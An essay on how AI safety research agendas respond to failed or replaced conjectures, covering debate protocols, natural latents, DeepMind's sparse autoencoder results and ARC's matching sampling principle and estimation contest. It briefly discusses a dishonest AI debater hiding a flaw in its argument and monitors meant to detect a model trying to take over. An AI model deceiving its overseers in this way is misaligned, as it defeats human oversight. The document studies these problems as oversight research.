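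*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the obstacle by assuming that one AI can write out its whole argument. A second AI then points to a bad step, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For a long legal contract, a person might need to read only a few sentences. But the first AI must be able to write out reasoning that people could in principle check in full, and it can no longer expand only the part in dispute.

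*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored this ability. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error will be about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

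An estimator could also use the same method against an honest argument. If it gave each of ten true parts a 90% chance of being right and treated them as independent, it would give a conclusion that needs all ten only a 35% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all of 100 parts has ρ = 100. If exactly one part, chosen at random, is wrong, each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

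Stability is a matter of degree. An argument that splits each claim into q parts has a ρ of at most q, since the chance that any part is wrong is at most qε. The method saves work compared with writing the argument out in full only when ρ is much smaller than q. A large ρ also weakens the incentive to be honest. After d rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which for three rounds is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. The worst-case bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which exceeds a billion for q = 10, though practical training might need much less.

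In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. They replaced that definition, which limited the chance that a part of an argument is wrong given the other parts, with one that limits only each part's overall chance of being wrong. The new condition seems harder for an argument to meet, because the argument must also cope with coordinated errors, such as when exactly one of 100 parts is always wrong.

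### A false lemma about natural latents

Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions has led to a more precise theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables (latents). It looks for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's. Such conditions might help people translate between their own concepts and an AI system's.

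A reader of their work gave the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. The temperature is a natural latent if, once you know it, looking at the mirror gives you no more information about your skin, and if you can learn as much about the temperature from either sign alone as from both together. It is a "stochastic" latent here because you can't work out its exact value from the signs. A "deterministic" natural latent is one that you can work out almost exactly from either sign. If mirrors fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures, an example would be whether the temperature is in that range.

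Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves and announced a proof in August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They said they would largely abandon stochastic latents, rewrite an earlier paper, and treat the theorem as the foundation of nearly all their later work on natural latents.

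The proof depended on a lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the example, you replace the true temperature with one drawn at random from those that the mirror makes likely. The mirror then gives you all the information that the two signs together contain about the new temperature. The lemma was that your skin does almost as well, with an error at most nine times the original error ε. They measured errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which behaves like a squared distance when two distributions are very similar. Their argument took three steps of length √ε, so the total distance was at most 3√ε and the error at most 9ε. To extend the argument to larger errors, they shrank every error until the approximation seemed safe.

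Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they were studying the proof to gain experience and found the flaw after about 20 hours. The approximation needs the ratio between two probabilities to be close to 1, but shrinking only makes the difference between them small. If the two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, shrinking might reduce these to 0.002 and 0.001, but one is still twice the other. They published a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and soon found others in which it grew without limit. Both pairs of researchers had seen similar cases in numerical searches and had dismissed them as rounding errors.

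Wentworth and Lorell posted updates beneath the *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* post as they checked the counterexample. They soon wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. They proposed a replacement lemma, refuted its most general version by computer, and proved one of the special cases they needed.

By the end of October they also had a version of the original lemma that measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither distribution can give an event more than twice its average probability, so the error is no longer enormous when one makes an event nearly impossible and the other doesn't. With this measure, the new latent's errors are at most five times the total of the old latent's errors. But they conceded that they needed a better reason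 for choosing it.

The conjecture they had used the lemma to prove was still open, and Harwood and Gillen still believed it. In the cases they could optimise by computer, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gave a simple upper limit on the deterministic error, which comes from using either a copy of one of the two observations or a constant as the latent. If stochastic latents could never do much better than this limit, the conjecture would follow. A reader ruled this approach out with an example in which two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, while Harwood's limit is k bits.

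Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two. Seven months later, in August, Lorell announced a Lean-checked proof he had made with the help of language models, with a constant of 1,771 instead of the earlier 9. Others have since reduced this to below 100, and the true value seems to be around 2. One of those contributors doubted that the theorem mattered much to the wider agenda, although Wentworth and Lorell had called it foundational.

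### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Among the four cases, the clearest change in research direction followed an experiment. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from many such lists. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to a concept people can recognise. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

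The team then tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of detector for harmful intent in users' prompts and tried them on prompts unlike the training data. One kind was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, and the other used entries from an SAE's dictionary.

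According to the anonymous notes *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the test prompts contained new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The linear probes performed nearly perfectly and the SAE detectors did worse, although the team had expected a detector based on a few meaningful SAE entries to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training data. Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

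The DeepMind team also cited parallel work as a reason. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match SAE results that had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that this happened repeatedly, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win!" The result is more credible because they had hoped for the opposite. But two of them, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team, so the studies weren't fully independent. Kantamneni and colleagues add that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

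Researchers elsewhere continued to use SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares SAEs with random baselines, still describes them as a popular tool. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against, so people can reasonably disagree about how much to conclude from one failed application.

The DeepMind result settled much less than Gödel's theorems did, yet the team changed direction quickly. One probable reason is that the experiment compared SAEs with an alternative that took little compute and worked well. The debate researchers had no comparable replacement, so they had more reason to repair their existing method.

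### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. A physicist has to combine the hypothesis with other assumptions to predict anything, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1850, Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists who thought light consisted of particles had predicted the opposite. Duhem pointed out that their prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts those particles, so someone could in principle have kept the particle theory and changed the other assumptions.

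The DeepMind team's prediction also depended on four assumptions: that SAEs find a model's concepts, that detectors built from concepts generalise better, that the team's own SAEs were good enough, and that harmful intent was a fair test. According to the anonymous notes, the team later became less confident in the second assumption. If it is false, the experiment is weaker evidence against the first.

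Mathematics leaves fewer assumptions in question. A refutation shows that the formal statement is false, but a group that acts on the refutation also assumes that the statement captures the informal claim and that the agenda needs that claim. In the natural latents case, the counterexample refuted a lemma, which invalidated one proof of the conjecture but did not show that the conjecture was false.

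How much a failure should lower a group's credence in its main claim depends on how far it trusted the other assumptions. Suppose a group gives the main claim a credence of 0.7 and a helping assumption a credence of 0.8, treats the two as independent, and expects a test to succeed only if both are true. If the test fails, its credence in the main claim becomes

0.7 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

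With the payoffs used earlier, a group that was fully committed would now leave, because its credence of 0.32 in the main claim is below 1/3. If it had given the helping assumption a credence of only 0.5, its credence in the main claim would have fallen only to 0.54, and it would hedge instead. A group that wants to stay can therefore decide after the failure that it never much trusted the helping assumption. Writing down both credences before the test prevents this.

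### Repair and evasion

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought some of this protectiveness was healthy. In his account, a research programme has a core that its members refuse to give up and a belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus wasn't following the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, proposed an unknown planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its amendments lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

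Astronomers couldn't know in advance that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't, so this test works best in hindsight. Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics is more immediately useful. Under Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. A square picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians could declare that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Or they could look for the step in the proof that fails for the frame, and make that step a condition of the theorem. The usual proof removes one face and flattens the rest onto a table, which is impossible for a frame. The amended theorem covers solids that can be flattened this way.

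An honest repair usually resembles the second response. People admit that the old statement was false, trace the new condition to the place where the argument broke, and say which cases they have given up. Others must also be able to check the condition without already knowing whether the conclusion is true. Gentzen's work meets this standard because he identified exactly the extra assumption he needed. Wentworth and Lorell's change of measure largely meets it too. Some suspicion was justified while they had no independent reason for the new measure, but the 2026 proof uses the original measure.

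The debate results are harder to judge. On the favourable reading, requiring stability is an exemplary repair, because it excludes the arguments that caused the trouble, those that a few hidden errors could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method rejects some correct arguments, but argue that it has to, because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Even without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument.

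On the unfavourable reading, researchers have narrowed the goal each time they hit the obstacle. In 2018 the theory covered any problem in PSPACE. By 2023 the AI had to write out its whole argument, and by 2025 it had to find a stable one. Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that robust arguments could be trusted, but worried that many important decisions don't have them. The 2025 theorem covers robust arguments and does not address that worry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is natural when human judgements are imprecise, but their example, a majority of many studies, is favourable, whereas long proofs and complicated plans often need every step to be right.

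The repair looks mathematically legitimate. Whether it rescues the agenda depends on how many safety-relevant questions have stable arguments, which the theorem can't establish. Researchers could learn more by listing such questions in advance and trying to construct a stable argument for each.

### A commitment written in advance

It is much easier to agree on what counts as a repair before anyone needs one. A group can write down which amendments it will accept, how much effort will move after a refutation, who will judge, and by what date. For the group that hopes to forecast a language model's failures from its internal arithmetic, the commitment might look like this:

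| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Result that counts | A refutation that survives corrections to the wording and that a proof checker or two outside mathematicians have confirmed |
| Allowed amendment | One new condition that people can check without knowing whether the conclusion holds, and that at least eight of ten networks named today satisfy |
| Effort that moves | Half the people searching for an algorithm switch to ordinary tests within a month, and the rest follow if there is no allowed amendment after six months |
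| Judges | Three people outside the group, at least one of whom already doubts the agenda |
| Dates | A ruling within 60 days of any proposed amendment, and a review of the whole commitment after two years |

The ten named networks are meant to keep the group from saving the theorem by excluding every case it cares about. Debate researchers could use ten safety questions in the same way. ARC has said it may pivot, but that statement only loosely covers the first row and doesn't cover the others.

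The bounty for natural latents came closer. Under its terms, a deterministic error two or three times the stochastic one would be fine, and anything much larger might be a judgement call. A counterexample could also earn part of the prize, depending on how thoroughly it ended hope for similar conjectures. Because the target was written down, anyone can see that 1,771 is far from it. But the terms covered only how $500 would be awarded, not how Wentworth and Lorell would spend their time, and they were their own judges.

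One serious objection is that a commitment binds people before they understand the result. Wentworth and Lorell were at one point more than 80% sure that their conjecture had a fatal flaw, and a strict rule might have made them drop it, although it turned out to be true. A rule that ended all work on consistency proofs in 1931 would have stopped Gentzen. An unexpected refutation often contains information that nobody could have considered when writing the rule.

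A fixed period for repairs meets much of this objection with a modest loss of payoff. Suppose the group has four years left, its earlier payoffs build up evenly over that time, and it hedges for six months before deciding. If the claim is beyond repair, the delay reduces its payoff from 6 to 5.75. If the claim can be repaired and the group finds out how, it gets about 9.6, compared with 3 if it leaves at once. Even with only a 20% chance of finding an existing repair in that time, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that a repair exists is above about 13%.

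The same calculation shows why the group needs a deadline. If it starts out 20% confident that a repair exists, six months without success should lower this to about 17%, and a year to about 14%. Since there is also less time left to benefit from a repair, a second six months is still worth trying but a third isn't. People who have spent a year on a repair may find that hard to accept, so they should set the deadline before they start.

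The judges should be able to overrule the commitment if the refutation reveals something the researchers plainly hadn't foreseen, provided the judges publish their reasons. This leaves some room for evasion, but a stricter rule would encourage groups to choose conjectures that nobody is likely to refute, or to define a refutation so narrowly that no result would count. A funder can reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance to keep paying people who change course.

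## Replacing a conjecture when beliefs change

A group can have good reasons to stop organising its work around a conjecture before anyone proves or refutes it. The group may have become so sure of the claim that neither result would change its plans, or learned that nobody is likely to settle it in time. It may also have found a way to state a more important claim.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its guiding conjecture in 2025 without having proved or refuted the old one. As ARC explains in *Competing with sampling*, it had been looking for mechanistic estimates, which deduce a system's behaviour from its structure, but it had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. It then chose random sampling as the benchmark. The new conjecture, the matching sampling principle, gave its researchers questions they could answer within months, such as whether an estimator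 can match sampling on a particular kind of network. ARC apparently still believed the old conjecture, that surprising behaviour always has a reason, but it could test the new one piece by piece.

### What the principle requires

Suppose a network with architecture M and parameters θ maps an input x to a number M_θ(x). In ARC's intended use, this number is 1 if the model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so its average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. We can estimate this average by sampling, which means running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of M_θ(x). If ε = 0.01, we run the network 10,000 times, and the expected squared error is 1/10,000 of the variance.

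ARC's first version of the principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For all parameters θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε above 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the cost of sampling up to a constant factor.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² · Var(M_θ(x)), which is the expected squared error of sampling.
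3. G is mechanistic.

ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will easily beat it on highly structured ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling until the whole catastrophe occurred would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

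Some networks have little structure to exploit, which is why the principle asks only for a match. Suppose the output depends on just ten input bits, and the results for their 1,024 combinations look like coin flips. An estimator with time to check 512 combinations can assume that half of the others give a 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what sampling achieves with 512 runs. (With ten checks, the error would be about a hundredth of sampling's.)

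The second condition is strictest when the output never varies. The variance is then zero and a single sample gives the exact average, so G has to be exact too. But a mechanistic estimate can't be based on seeing one output, or a hundred, and assuming the rest are the same. It needs an explanation of why the output never varies, so the new principle still depends on the old idea that such explanations exist.

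### An explanation that gives away the answer

The first version has a loophole, as did several of ARC's drafts of the no-coincidence conjecture. The explanation π can simply contain the average, and G can output it without using any of the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to give the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator now has to work out the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for a context that someone picks at random after the explanation is complete. The second condition becomes

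average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var(M_θ(c, x)).

For example, c might be a chess position and x the random choices that two programs make as they play on from it. The explanation π can't list the chance of winning from every position, because π has to be about as short as the network's own parameters, and a 100-bit c has about 10³⁰ possible values. The repair works only if the context c is long, since a table of answers would fit in π if c had just a few bits.

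G has to be accurate on average over contexts, but it may be badly wrong about a few. ARC couldn't require accuracy for every context c, because if the network treats c as a program and runs it, G would have to predict even the worst program anyone could write, using an explanation written before anyone chose the program.

ARC has also looked for simpler versions of the principle. In one, ε is always 1, so G gets roughly the time of a single run and has to match the error of a single sample. Applying this version to a network that averages 100 runs of M_θ recovers the condition for ε = 0.1. The two versions aren't quite equivalent, because the original needs one estimator that works for any number of runs. ARC has shown that it would be enough to prove the principle for one architecture, a universal Turing machine with a limit of a million steps. This machine can run any program, and a network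 is a program only slightly longer than its parameters.

### Finding the explanation during training

All of these versions are only about whether an explanation exists. Like the no-coincidence conjecture, they address the bet that Christiano thinks is very likely to succeed. ARC's "train and explain" version addresses the bet he gives less than even odds, that people can find explanations with reasonable effort.

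This version adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π. The claim is that for every T there is an E, with a running time at most a constant multiple of T's, such that G meets the same three conditions on average over seeds and contexts.

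If explaining a network took as long as training it, a developer would pay twice as much for a network with an explanation. ARC calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe, and it probably is. But the O-notation would also allow a factor of 1,000, which no company would pay. A proof would also show only that a suitable E exists for each T, so researchers might still have to design the explaining algorithm for the training method that companies use.

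E receives the seed because a program can probably be scrambled beyond analysis, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation. If E received only the finished weights, T could build a simple network and scramble it, and E could extract no more than it would get by running the network on various inputs. With the seed, E can repeat the training, copy the simple network before T scrambles it, and use the copy as the explanation. ARC plans to watch training because analysing finished weights is hopeless in the worst case.

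Obfuscation doesn't refute the existence versions, because they allow an explanation from any source, including one that contains the unscrambled network. But it means that a group that knows an explanation exists can't find it just by working harder on the finished network.

G does not check the explanation it receives, whereas the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture must resist misleading advice on 99% of random circuits. ARC does not require G to check explanations because some correct ones may be too hard to prove. For example, suppose T tries many networks and keeps the one whose average is, by luck, furthest from what its structure suggests. E observes the selection, so it can report that the network is an unlucky one, but it has no short proof of this. ARC considered requiring explanations that G could check, and estimated that G would need up to |θ| times as long to run, where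 |θ| is the length of the parameters. That would be impractical for a network with a billion parameters.

### What counts as mechanistic?

The first two conditions are precise, but ordinary sampling already meets both on average. Only the third condition keeps that fact from proving the principle, and it relies on the word "mechanistic", for which ARC has no formal definition. ARC says its opinions about the word are strong enough to guide its own research. That may be true, but a conjecture meant to change minds outside ARC needs a more precise definition.

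As in the earlier example about prime factors, ARC's working rule is not to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. Winer applies this rule to single neurons, correlations between neurons, and any complicated object that an estimator derives from the network.

Even ARC's descriptions of a mechanistic algorithm differ slightly. *Competing with sampling* suggests a rough test, which is whether the algorithm avoids random sampling. Winer lets an estimator choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

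A sceptic and a proponent could therefore disagree about almost any result. If nobody can find a mechanistic estimator for some architecture, the sceptic will call that architecture a counterexample, and the proponent will say that nobody has found the right explanation yet. If someone does produce an accurate estimator, the sceptic may say that it relies on sampling in some hidden way.

A partial remedy is to drop the word "mechanistic" and require an estimator to beat sampling by a stated factor. Plain sampling can't meet that condition, so a theorem or an experiment can settle whether an estimator does. This works for particular kinds of network, but it can't replace the general principle, because ARC expects there will often be a range of compute budgets where even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling.

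### Random problems and random networks

ARC's first success was on a half-space problem, which is to estimate how likely a random direction in n-dimensional space is to be within 90 degrees of all of k other random directions. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. If the k directions were exactly perpendicular, the probability would be 2⁻ᵏ, but random directions overlap a little. ARC's estimator accounts for the directions one at a time, and after each one it replaces the function it has built with the closest low-degree polynomial. According to ARC, this competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and similar methods work for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random ±1 matrices.

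The next case was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a simple function to the results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve. Their estimator starts from the known input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K takes more computation but gives a better estimate in wide enough networks.

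Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, their estimator matches the accuracy of sampling in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width and ε is the target error. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem assumes that the simple functions are polynomials and that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

They tested the method on networks of width 256 with the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They tracked cumulants up to order 4, compared the estimates with the results of about 17 billion samples, and averaged over five random seeds. With the same amount of compute, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the estimates began to do worse than sampling when they included cumulants of order 4.

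The results for rare events are closer to what ARC needs. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded a high threshold. Their estimator used about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually miss any event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer (about 1 in 570,000), the estimator's typical error was still less than 30% of the true probability. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

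These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The estimator does less well in actual running time, because many small operations that hardly affect the count take up most of it. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers keeps growing, or when the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

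### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the depth problem to everyone through a contest, announced in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) and run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score is the squared error, reduced by up to half for using less than the budget. The rules allow any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's description includes a prediction that the best possible algorithms will be mechanistic, "but the leaderboard will decide".

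The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 with 16 layers to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

That is reasonable for a contest meant to develop mechanistic methods, but it makes the second phase a weaker test of the principle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in the first phase and is 1/64 in the second, the same as in the networks with four hidden layers on which ARC had already beaten sampling. Difficulty doesn't depend only on this ratio, since the method also needs more computation as depth increases, and the organisers still expect 16 layers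 to be difficult. Even so, a mechanistic win in the second phase would be weaker evidence about deep networks than one in the first phase would have been.

The first phase is only mild evidence against the principle, because a few weeks of competition can't show that no better method exists. The public also knows little about what the leading entrants did. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published methods, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The survey attributes the lack of documentation to the score prizes, because entrants competing for them do best by keeping their methods private.

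ARC also awards prizes for the best algorithmic contribution at its own discretion, and is most interested in mechanistic methods (Alignment Research Center, *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). Anyone can verify the contest's other prizes, but these depend, like the principle itself, on how ARC understands the undefined word "mechanistic."

Submissions for the second phase closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant on the contest's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

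### Trained networks

The principle is doubtful because of learned structure, which random weights don't contain. The half-space and random MLP problems don't need an explanation π, because there is nothing in particular to explain. AIcrowd describes random networks as the base case and trained ones as the ultimate goal.

ARC does have an idea for getting from one to the other. If a network's structure makes an estimator inaccurate, someone who understood that structure could probably describe the network more briefly. The explanation could be this shorter description, and once G was given it, what remained might look random enough for the methods that work on random networks. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines the whole network, but running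 it means repeating the training. He suggests the explanation might consist of this program followed by a series of others, each longer and faster than the last.

He calls these thoughts half-baked. He would regard continued failure on toy examples in this part of the plan as a huge red flag.

ARC has tried one toy example in which training supplies part of the structure. The network has a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and ordinary gradient descent trains only the second layer. Tracking low-order cumulants may fail here, because training can make the high-order ones the largest. ARC plans to approximate the network by a polynomial and put the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. It believes it can learn these coefficients alongside the network. G then has to sum an infinite series to turn the coefficients into an estimate. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if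 the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues listed trained MLPs as a key open challenge.

They had also tried using their estimates to train a network. A student of width 8 learned to copy a random teacher of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. This may be because the guarantees hold only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns.

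The most difficult evidence for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes from very small, fully trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent most of its time on the networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
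|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about 1 time in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the 10-parameter network, researchers divided the inputs into regions where the output is a linear function and checked each region. In the two regions that account for nearly all the errors, the network weighs its two inputs equally to within about 1 part in 2,048, and the error rate follows from that by geometry. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the 32-parameter network they also had to use approximate symmetries.

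Neither method was enough for the 432-parameter network. The researchers found several neurons that track the largest number so far while leaving one number out, which is a sensible way to look for the second largest. They used this idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons are too densely connected to read this way, and small errors in the approximations add up. For ARC, the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy, though people who wanted a human-readable account might consider it decent progress.

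The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling. Since anyone can look up the 95.3% figure, a method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, or over networks trained from different seeds. ARC says matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

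Another commenter replied that they had already done it with a private tool, and gave a summary written by an AI model. The summary lists the accuracy of the 432-parameter network, computed from the weights, as 0.953019, exactly the same as the result from sampling. That is a little suspicious, because samples have random errors, and an independent calculation would be expected to match to six decimal places only with tens of billions of samples. The tool may instead have sorted the errors in one set of samples into categories, which would still be sampling by ARC's standards. Without a definition of "mechanistic" or access to the tool, outsiders can't tell whether the calculation was mechanistic.

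### Comparing the two conjectures

The earlier tests give quite different results for ARC's old and new conjectures. The table uses the train-and-explain version of the new conjecture because that version tests the doubtful claim.

| | No-coincidence conjecture | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Surprising behaviour always has a reason | Finding the reason costs about as much as training the network |
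| Christiano's belief in the claim | Very likely | Less than even odds |
| If the answer is yes | ARC continues as before | ARC moves on to real-world data and to training against its estimates, and sceptics have a reason to join |
| If the answer is no | ARC may pivot | ARC's planned route fails |
| Chance of an answer in time | Very low, since a refutation would prove P ≠ NP and ARC doesn't expect a proof | Low for the whole principle, but much better for particular networks |

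Success would give ARC a usable estimator. In Christiano's example, a chess program stops trying to win in certain situations. The estimator would not produce a verbal description of this, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would drop. Similarly, its estimate of the chance that an investigator would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

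With the payoffs used earlier, an answer is worth 0.6 to a group whose credence in the claim is 0.9 and 2.4 to a group whose credence is 0.4. If the first answer had a 1% chance of arriving in time and the second a 30% chance, their expected values would be 0.006 and 0.72. These figures are invented, but ARC's change of conjecture looks right for any numbers of roughly this size.

The new conjecture is less clearly two-sided for ARC itself. ARC is already working on the principle as hard as it can, and a success would lead to the next steps in its existing plan. A failure is more likely to change its course. Christiano writes that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training does. For other researchers, a success may matter more than a failure, because many of them now prefer less ambitious work on the grounds that nobody can fully explain a network.

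In the second half of 2026, Christiano wrote that a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months, a period that will end in 2027. He thinks so because the bet is now specific and falsifiable, but in his post he doesn't specify what would count as failure or what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would do next. On 12 November 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was Winer's overview from June, so most of the public evidence since then comes from the contest, which concerns only random networks.

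A failure of this kind will probably consist of months in which nobody finds a method. That won't refute the claim, so the group will have to judge how strongly it counts against it. The 432-parameter network could serve as the test. Suppose a group gives the claim a credence of 0.4 and is therefore hedging. It expects a 50% chance of matching sampling on this network within a year if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, since people might manage such a small network by hand. A success would raise its credence to 0.77 and it would commit, while a failure would lower it to 0.27 and it would leave. The test is therefore two-sided for this group, and worth about 0.64.

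The result depends on what the group expected beforehand. If it had expected only a 20% chance of succeeding within the year, assuming the claim is true, a failure would leave its credence in the claim at 0.37, and it would keep hedging. ARC could avoid revising its expectations after a bad year by publishing its estimates for the AlgZoo networks now, along with the most resources it would spend on an explanation, as a multiple of those used in training.

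A group that replaces a conjecture should also say what happens to any promise attached to the old one. Otherwise it could avoid acting on an unwelcome refutation by replacing the conjecture shortly before the refutation arrives. ARC doesn't appear to have done this, since no refutation was in sight and the new claim is riskier. Its statement that it may pivot applies to the no-coincidence conjecture, but is still relevant because the new principle also needs explanations to exist. The simplest course would be for ARC to keep that statement and add a second one for the matching sampling principle, with a date.
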